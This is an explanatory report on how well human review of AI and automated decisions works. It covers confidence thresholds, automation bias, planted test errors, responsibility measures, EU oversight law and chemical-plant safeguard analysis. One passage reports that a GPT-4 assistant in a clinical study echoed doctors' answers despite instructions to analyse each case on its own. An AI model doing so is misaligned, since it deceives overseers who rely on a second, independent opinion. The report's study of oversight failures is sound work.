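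The best division of work between people and AI changes as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, using the earlier estimate of V(x). The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation fell to 0.4 percentage points. Out of 10,000 statements, people would check 1,390, and about 40 more would be decided correctly than under full automation, or one more for every 35 checks. If people decided everything with the AI's help, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%.

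These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old model's. The answer key is also wrong or ambiguous in places, including for 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment treated every mistake as equally serious. However, an earlier study of radiologists reached a similar conclusion. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), unless radiologists' errors in using AI can be corrected, the best arrangement assigns cases either to people or to AI, but rarely to a person assisted by AI.

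An organisation can also divide the work within each case. Software might extract the figures from an applicant's payslips while an officer judges whether the job is secure. In the October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments with some division of labour had better combined results relative to the better of the person and the AI working alone (p = 0.031). This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests. Their 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

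### Two equally accurate systems that need different amounts of review

Escalating a system's low-confidence answers to a person works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *READY or Not* with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician.

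The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They required strong statistical evidence that at least 76% of the final answers would be right. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate on the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%.

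The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, Sonnet 5 assigned higher confidence to the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. At 10,000 cases a year, the number of cases needing review would differ by 960.

No clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time, well above most detection rates in the experiments on reviewers. With their thresholds, GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right at least 67.7% of the time.

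Most of the remaining errors would be in cases that nobody reviewed. With Sonnet 5, the estimated final accuracy was 85.6%, or 144 errors in 1,000 cases. Reviewers would make about 30 of these errors, and the other 114 would be among the 704 answers kept without review because the system's confidence was high enough. A hospital could estimate its number of unreviewed errors by having clinicians check a random sample of the answers that were not escalated.

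The amount of review also depends on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but it needed far more review (61.9% compared with 33.9%) because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. A buyer should therefore compare systems at several reliability targets.

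Some systems need two thresholds. A fraud detector might clear payments scoring below 0.2, block those above 0.8, and send the rest to a person. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated this arrangement and found that widening the middle band eventually brings little improvement, because the machine already gets the added cases right.

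### Asking for the person's judgment first

Reviewers cannot anchor on the machine's answer if they form an opinion before seeing it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements whether defendants were likely to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, and the others judged it afterwards.

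In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged it before seeing the AI's answer were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the answer first. After the first group saw the AI's answer and could change their minds, only 43.2% gave the right final answer. In the group that saw the AI's answer first, 34.2% were right after confirming or changing it. The difference between 43.2% and 34.2% could be due to chance.

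Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer outright (10 in the judgment-first group and 15 in the other). Many instead chose a "medium" probability of guilt, between the answer the evidence supported and the AI's answer. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw its answer first got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone.

Other experiments have been more favourable to having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one on pretrial risk in which people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate. They also describe one on nutrition in which judging first reduced the damage from wrong AI advice.

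With a more accurate AI, the order mattered less. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a customised GPT-4's analysis of a patient either before or after making their own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone, which scored at least 87%.

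Judging first also took doctors who followed the instructions longer, an average of 723 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first. The AI was not fully independent either, because it received the doctors' answers when they asked for a second opinion and tended to repeat them, despite being instructed to analyse the case by itself first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to keep the person's answer out of the AI's input.

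The results of Agudo and colleagues also suggest that, if reviewers often abandon a correct first judgment, the organisation could record that judgment and send any disagreement with the machine to a third person. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which would add considerable work. Suppose a machine gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a reviewer gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 1,400 of 10,000 cases, and the machine would be right in 950 of those. Another 50 errors would go unnoticed because both made the same mistake.

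### Planting known errors

Airport security officers rarely see a real bomb or gun, so many airports insert pre-recorded images of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require this and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats. The planted images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. The study examined the quality of the images but did not measure whether planting them helps officers find more real weapons.

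Planted errors help measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, even if they do not change how reviewers behave. A lender that adds 100 files with known mistakes to 10,000 real ones increases the reviewers' work by 1% and can estimate their detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. The lender needs to remove the planted files before they cause any payment or refusal, and the mistakes have to resemble the ones its model makes.

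Signal detection theory suggests that planted errors would also make reviewers more suspicious, because errors would seem more common. Suppose the earlier reviewer checks 10,000 decisions from a machine with a 1% error rate. If planted errors led the reviewer to act as if 5% of decisions were wrong, they would correct about 27 of the 100 real errors instead of 7, but overturn about 60 correct decisions instead of 4. That would be worthwhile at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, but not where both mistakes are equally bad.

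### Caseloads and the effort of correcting

A cap on caseloads should help if reviewers miss errors because they are tired or rushed, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which could reflect fatigue or differences between testers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, tested time pressure and found that it moved people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the study recorded few cases of it and could have missed a difference.

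In the workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses, although the workshops did not measure which approach caught more errors.

The staffing cost of a cap is easier to predict. If a lender reviews 1,000 files a day and lowers the daily limit per reviewer from 100 files to 50, it needs 20 reviewers instead of 10. Without the extra staff, applicants wait longer or half of the files go through unread. Escalating fewer cases can reduce the load without hiring, as in MASAI, but it leaves more of the system's high-confidence mistakes uncorrected.

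Human review may work better when corrections are easy to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Requiring a written reason for every override may therefore discourage corrections, because accepting the machine's answer is quicker. Organisations could also ask for a short reason for acceptances, at least in a random sample of cases, but that would slow down the review of correct decisions.

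### Showing uncertainty and explanations

A simple display of uncertainty can work as well as a precise one. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the probability as one of three levels did as well as those who saw the exact figure. Both groups did better than people working without AI, but people in both groups still overruled the AI when it was confident and usually right.

Giving reviewers explanations of the AI's output has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments that included explanations (p = 0.002). This is another correlation, and it could arise if explanations make people more likely to follow an AI that performs better than they do. Agarwal and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations had little overall effect on accuracy. But the loan evaluators in Tian Lu's field experiment chose better cases to override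 when they could see the main reasons for the model's output.

Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on tasks suited to their field. However, training experts about AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model.

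Replacing recommendations with another form of help can change the kinds of errors people make without changing the number. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared a system that recommends an answer with one that helps people test possible answers against the evidence. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, and experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

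## Who is held responsible when a person has signed off?

Even when human review is well designed, some approved decisions go wrong, and the person who approved them may be blamed despite having had little influence on the result. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, which had left emergency braking to her. European law requires more than a person's formal approval, but the EU has postponed some of the relevant rules until December 2027.

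### Cause, blame and payment

Suppose a software fault leads a lender's model to approve a €15,000 loan, an officer clicks "approve" after ten seconds, and the borrower defaults. The fault caused the loss, because the lender would have paid out the money even without the officer. But her name is on the file, so her manager may blame her. The lender bears the loss unless it can recover some of it from the software's vendor. If the contract requires the lender's staff to check every output, the vendor can contest the claim by arguing that the officer failed to do so.

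In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility (the duties an organisation gives someone) from causal responsibility (that person's actual contribution to the outcome). The two can differ when the person lacks the authority to act, the system is too opaque to control, or the person's actions rarely change the result. The law may still hold the person fully responsible. In Michigan, the agency's witness attributed fraud decisions to an examiner, although they had gone through in batches within seconds.

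The organisation can also be blamed. A Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings without reading them, but UK regulators fined the firm for weak controls.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term is borrowed from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the reputation of the technology.

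One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. The press nevertheless blamed human error in early headlines, and a presidential commission concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

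Safety rules can encourage this kind of blame. Under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to regain control, as on Air France 447, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly. Elish argues that this leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is a counterexample. Technicians triggered a software error when they typed an incorrect series of commands very quickly. The screen indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so they gave it again, and patients received massive overdoses. Press reports blamed the computer even though a human mistake had triggered the error. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced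 the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the public understood them, so the article does not show how often operators take undue blame. The operators at Three Mile Island did contribute to the accident. The concept is most useful as a warning to check how much control a person had before treating their mistake as the explanation.

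### The Uber test-car death

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked back at the road about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

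Vasquez did have some control. The car was approaching at 45 mph (about 20 metres per second). A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard would need roughly 60 metres to stop. An attentive driver who noticed Herzberg three seconds before impact could have barely avoided her, although it was dark and a person might have noticed her later than the sensors did.

Uber's decisions made Vasquez's attention more important. Its software disabled the Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, according to the reporting Elish cites. Uber had also put only one employee in the car, which Vasquez's lawyer argued made a crash inevitable, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone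 on the passenger seat while she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used.

The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers, and a lack of measures to prevent their complacency. All six of its new recommendations were for organisations, including Uber, Arizona and the federal road-safety regulator.

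Prosecutors divided the blame differently. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The office did not explain its reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

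Elish's concept therefore fits the criminal cases better than the NTSB's investigation. Only the driver faced criminal punishment, although Uber had decided how much to rely on her. But her inattention was a cause of the crash, so she was not just a scapegoat. Blaming her also did not fully protect the technology, since Arizona's governor barred Uber from continuing its tests.

### How much of the decision was the reviewer's?

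Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to the decisions they sign. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the person's decision. If the person has the final word, their share of responsibility is:

H(X|Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is how uncertain the decision is before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is how uncertain it remains afterwards. For a yes-or-no decision where yes has probability p, the entropy is −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

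Suppose a model recommends approving half of all loan applications, and an officer reverses 1% of its recommendations, equally often in each direction. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so H(X) is 1. Given the recommendation, the officer's decision is 99% predictable, so its remaining entropy is about 0.08. The officer's share is therefore 8%, and the machine's is 92%.

| Recommendations the officer reverses | Officer's share of responsibility |
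|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last two rows show that the measure reflects how independent an officer is of the model, not how good their judgement is. An officer who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 100%, while one who always does the opposite of what the model recommends gets 0%, because the model still determines every result. An officer who reads every file carefully and agrees each time also gets 0%, as does one who never opens a file. A test with deliberate errors could distinguish those last two.

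Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system in which a person decides whether to engage a target. If the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share fell below 20%, even though they could always overrule it. If the two were equally good, the person's share was 40% to 60% when both were accurate and 60% to 80% when both were poor.

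The person's share of responsibility rises if they weigh the two kinds of error very differently from the machine's designers. With a machine three times as good as the person, a large difference in weighting raised the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A loan officer who puts far more weight on avoiding defaults than the model's designers did will follow the model less, even if it is more accurate than the officer.

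The calculation assumes that people are perfectly rational, know how good the machine is and have information it lacks. It also leaves out time pressure. On these assumptions, a small human share is the best response to a good machine, not laziness. A lender that improves its model should therefore expect its officers' share to shrink, and should not hold them responsible as if they still made the decisions. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine who caused a particular accident.

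### Does accountability make people check better?

Holding people accountable sometimes makes them check more, but just telling them they are responsible may not. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in a 2000 flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

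Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

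Kupfer and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction on people who used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. People told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the control group, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. One possible reason this result differs from the flight simulation's is that telling people they are responsible has little effect unless they expect somebody to examine their work.

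People may also discount responsibility that does not match their actual role. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people felt more responsible when their share of responsibility was larger under Douer and Meyer's model. About half of that effect came through how much they actually contributed. Telling an officer with an 8% share that the decision is entirely hers may therefore not convince her.

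Accountability can also change how people work with a machine without making them better at the task. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources with an AI partner. They took longer and did worse individually, while their AI partners did better. An organisation would need to check the combined result to know whether it had benefited.

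Fear of blame can lead people to choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people often work harder and decide better when they are accountable, but may decide worse if they try to anticipate what someone else wants. For some, following the machine is the safest choice. The Polish clerks feared having to defend an override, and US judges followed more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants before competitive elections.

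There is less evidence that accountability makes people override automated decisions to avoid blame. After hearing of a violent crime by someone on release, the weaker bail judges detained more low-risk defendants. They may have feared blame, but they may also have overestimated the danger.

An organisation can reduce both problems by judging people on how they reach decisions instead of how the decisions turn out. Researchers who study judgement generally favour this approach because holding people accountable for results can make them anxious and less open to complex reasoning. A lender could check that a loan officer opened the payslips and gave a verifiable reason for her decision, whether or not she followed the model. If it counts only the defaults on loans she approved, she may refuse good applicants to protect herself.

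### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises, or the person explicitly consents to. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

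An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve everything. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Kupfer and colleagues likewise argue that the reviewer has to actively assess the case rather than passively approve the decision.

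In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to companies that produce scores for others to use. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. A bank employee's signature therefore does not necessarily free the score's producer from Article 22.

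Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

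These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Both laws place their main duties on organisations rather than on individual reviewers, so a bank that gives its officers ten seconds to review each file cannot pass those duties to them by having them sign off. Because neither law sets a minimum review time or detection rate, an organisation needs other evidence that its reviews are meaningful.

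### Doctors' sign-offs at US health insurers

The best-known allegations of empty sign-offs concern the US health insurer Cigna. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged claims whose treatment did not match the diagnoses on Cigna's list, and doctors could sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

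Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. A patient could still receive a bill for a test the insurer refused to cover.

The review time alone does not show that the refusals were wrong. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly and a doctor has little to add. But if doctors almost always sign, their share of responsibility under Douer and Meyer's measure is close to zero, even though a doctor's name is on every refusal. If the plan promises that a doctor will judge medical necessity, the patient has not received that judgement, even if the refusal was correct.

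Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had dismissed five of the seven claims in a similar case against UnitedHealth, another insurer. The remaining two argue that UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised decisions by clinical staff, but an algorithm in effect made them. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage. Neither ruling determined whether the allegations were true, because at that stage judges consider only whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true.

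### Should rules require a human in the loop?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. Agencies can then use a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and blame that person when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

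The EDPS accepts much of this criticism in its September 2025 paper, which cites Green, but focuses more on repairing oversight. It recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as the decision-maker. It also calls for regular external audits of the reviewers as well as the software. One such audit found that Spanish police had followed a domestic-violence risk score in 95% of cases, though that figure, like the Polish clerks' low override rate, proves little by itself.

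The EDPS also warns against using operators as scapegoats. It says that after a failure, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, not just why the operator missed one. At Citigroup, they would ask why the covering desk received 284 alerts, as well as why it did not escalate them. The paper also proposes building distrust of reviewers into the process, for example by rotating them and letting affected people challenge decisions in court.

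Some financial regulators also doubt that a human in the loop is the right safeguard. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, suggested that it matters more for a firm to retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). UK banks already assign this accountability to a named senior manager for each main area of the business. That manager can change the model, the staffing and the trading limits, whereas a clerk can usually change only one case.

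Overall accountability works only if managers suffer some consequence for ignoring warnings like those in Michigan. It also does little for someone with an urgent individual problem. An applicant wrongly refused by a model needs someone who can check her payslips and reopen the file, even if a senior manager is responsible for the model.

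## How do risk managers and auditors classify human intervention points?

For each possible accident, engineers at chemical plants decide how much protection to expect from the people in an automated process. They count a person as a hazard if that person's mistake could start the accident and as a safeguard if that person could stop it, so the same operator can be both. They normally assume that even a trained operator fails one time in ten. Auditors and bank regulators use looser categories. The engineers' tests are useful in offices too, but most of the reviewers in experiments with AI failed far more often than one time in ten.

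### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen, to roughly the nearest factor of ten. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) explains that a person can enter the calculation in two places. A human error can be the initiating event, the failure or error that starts an accident sequence. A human response can be an independent protection layer, a safeguard that can stop the sequence regardless of what caused it or what other safeguards do. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

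An engineer works through these steps:

1. Choose one accident and one cause, such as a tank that overflows because its level controller fails.
2. Estimate how many times a year the cause occurs.
3. List the safeguards, and keep only those that qualify as independent protection layers.
4. Multiply the yearly frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand.
5. Compare the result with the highest frequency the company will accept, and add or improve layers if it is too high.

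Suppose the controller fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose the controller works, but once in ten years the operator opens the wrong valve. The operator's error started the sequence, so the engineer no longer counts the operator as a safeguard. Only the shutdown remains, and the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. To get back to once in 10,000 years, the company would need a shutdown that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

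The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If one broken sensor disables both the alarm and the shutdown in 1 of every 200 demands, the tank overflows at least once every 2,000 years rather than once every 10,000. The missing price in Citigroup's mistaken trade similarly weakened both the trader's check and the warning about the whole basket.

*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) puts the typical frequency of human errors that start accidents at 0.01 a year for a simple task with a good procedure, 0.1 for a moderately complex task, and 0.3 to 1 for a complex or stressful one. These yearly figures suit occasional tasks, but an error rate per decision is more useful for a loan officer who makes thousands of decisions a year.

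### When an operator's response counts as a safeguard

Engineers give a human response "credit" when they count it as a protection layer in the calculation. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out what a company has to show before a response gets credit.

| Test | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Independence | No single failure can disable both this response and another layer, and the operator did not cause the problem |
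| Capability | The operator can physically do the job, such as closing a stiff valve |
| Time | The operator can notice the problem, diagnose it and act before the accident becomes unavoidable |
| Written instructions | A troubleshooting guide covers this alarm |
| Training | Everyone who might be on duty has learned the response, including stand-ins |
| Validation | Drills or other evidence show that the response succeeds often enough |
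| Audit | Somebody checks the procedures, training and data, typically after one year and then every five years |

For the time test, Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator to finish within half the time it takes the process to become dangerous. They also want the operator to have more than 10 minutes for work out in the plant, or more than 5 for work done entirely in the control room. They allow 5 minutes for deciding what to do in a simple process and 10 in a complex one. If an operator needs 1 minute to notice an alarm, 10 to diagnose it and 6 to close a valve, the response takes 17 minutes and fails the test when the deadline is 15.

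An operator who has to diagnose a fault nobody has seen before does not count as a safeguard. Knight Capital's staff would have failed this test and the one for written instructions.

The usual probability of failure for a response that passes is 0.1, meaning the operator gets it right at least nine times in ten. Bridges and colleagues accept this figure without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can respond alone, and can see whether the action is working. Otherwise the company has to calculate the figure or measure it in drills. The figure fits older estimates that operators in nuclear control rooms had a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within 10 minutes and a 99% chance within 40.

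Engineers rarely claim a failure probability better than 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a Dow Chemical tool that checks only whether 0.1 is justified. According to Bridges and Clark, specialists sometimes use 0.01 when operators have more than 40 minutes to respond, but only after a much more detailed analysis.

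### Why the person who made the mistake gets no credit

An operator may open the wrong valve because of tiredness, illness, distraction or a faulty instruction. That cause may still be present when the alarm sounds a few minutes later, so Bridges and colleagues assume that the same operator will not correct the error.

Bridges and Clark extend the rule to the operator's whole workgroup, including the supervisor, because colleagues quickly come to trust each other. They allow exceptions if the second action happens somewhere else or much later, or if the alarm keeps repeating while there is still time to act. Three Citibank employees misunderstood the Revlon payment in the same way, which shows why a colleague's approval may add little protection.

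The rule is easy to break. In one of Rajeshkumar M.'s examples, an operator closes a valve by mistake, and "the operator" then has a 90% chance of responding correctly to the resulting alarm. If this is the same person, the example violates the article's requirement that somebody else respond. Without credit for the operator's response, the automatic shutdown would be allowed to fail at most once in 100 demands instead of once in 10.

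Giving no credit is a cautious planning assumption, since people do sometimes correct their own mistakes, as the Citigroup trader eventually did.

It can be hard to separate the operator who runs a process from the one who protects it. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes the tasks of operators at fuel depots like Buncefield in England, where a petrol tank overflowed and exploded in 2005. Operators calculated how much room a tank had, lined up the pipes, watched the tank fill and stopped the flow. The same operators also checked the levels and responded to alarms. After the accident, tank filling also relied on an electromechanical safeguard as the last layer of protection.

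Chambers worked for the laboratory of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and helped assess the analyses that fuel companies submitted after Buncefield. The companies often made optimistic claims about human reliability, rarely broke the operator's task into steps, and sometimes counted an operator as a safeguard because they could detect a hazard, without showing that they could then act on it. Chambers also warns that engineers who focus on calculating the probability of an error may neglect to look for ways to prevent it.

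An operator can also be one component of a safety system, for example by pressing an emergency shutdown button. According to Rajeshkumar M., the company then has to validate the button, the wiring, the procedure and the operator's training together. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the regulator HSE likewise expects more administration and documentation for alarms that a company relies on to prevent major accidents than for ordinary alarms.

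If a mistake would be too dangerous, Bridges and colleagues recommend a device that prevents it. With a captive key, a worker cannot open one valve until another is in the safe position. They estimate that the key fails once in 100 demands and costs $500 to $1,000. A pipe elbow that can connect to only one line at a time fails about once in 1,000 demands. Both devices are physical versions of a hard block.

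### What 98 drills can show

Bridges and colleagues report that three companies in Malaysia, Canada and the United States tested their operators on 12 critical alarms. In each drill, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators succeeded in all 98 drills. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes depending on the alarm, and operators had between 10 and 30 minutes to respond.

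Each alarm had only 5 to 12 drills, but a company would need 29 successes in a row to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below 10%. After five successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, and after twelve it could be as high as 22%.

Together, the 98 drills suggest a failure rate of at most about 3%, if the responses are similar enough to combine, as the three sites believed. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate because a real emergency is more stressful, but even 6% would be well below 0.1. However, the operators received a card instead of having to notice the alarm, so the drills left out the step that took most of the time in Citigroup's mistaken trade.

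Bridges and Clark estimate how much time it would take to drill every operator on every alarm response. A unit with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses needs 2,600 drills a year. At 10 minutes each, that is about 22 hours per operator, or roughly 1% of their working time. Testing a sample of similar responses would take much less time.

### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to make a mistake in a particular task. One of the best-known methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. Bridges and Clark reproduce the handbook's estimates of how often people skip a step.

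| How the person works | Chance of skipping a given step |
|---|---|
| Ticks off each step, up to 10 steps | 0.1% |
| Ticks off each step, more than 10 steps | 0.3% |
| Follows written steps without ticking them off, up to 10 steps | 0.3% |
| Follows written steps without ticking them off, more than 10 steps | 1% |
| Does not use the written procedure | 5% |

Small differences in the error rate per step add up over a long procedure. If errors are independent, someone who works through 50 steps has a 14% chance of skipping at least one when they tick off each step, 39% when they follow the written procedure without ticking steps off, and 92% when they ignore it. These estimates assume good working conditions. At one chemical site, staff made seven errors in 983 steps while starting up four processes, or about 0.7% per step. Four of those errors could have led to an accident.

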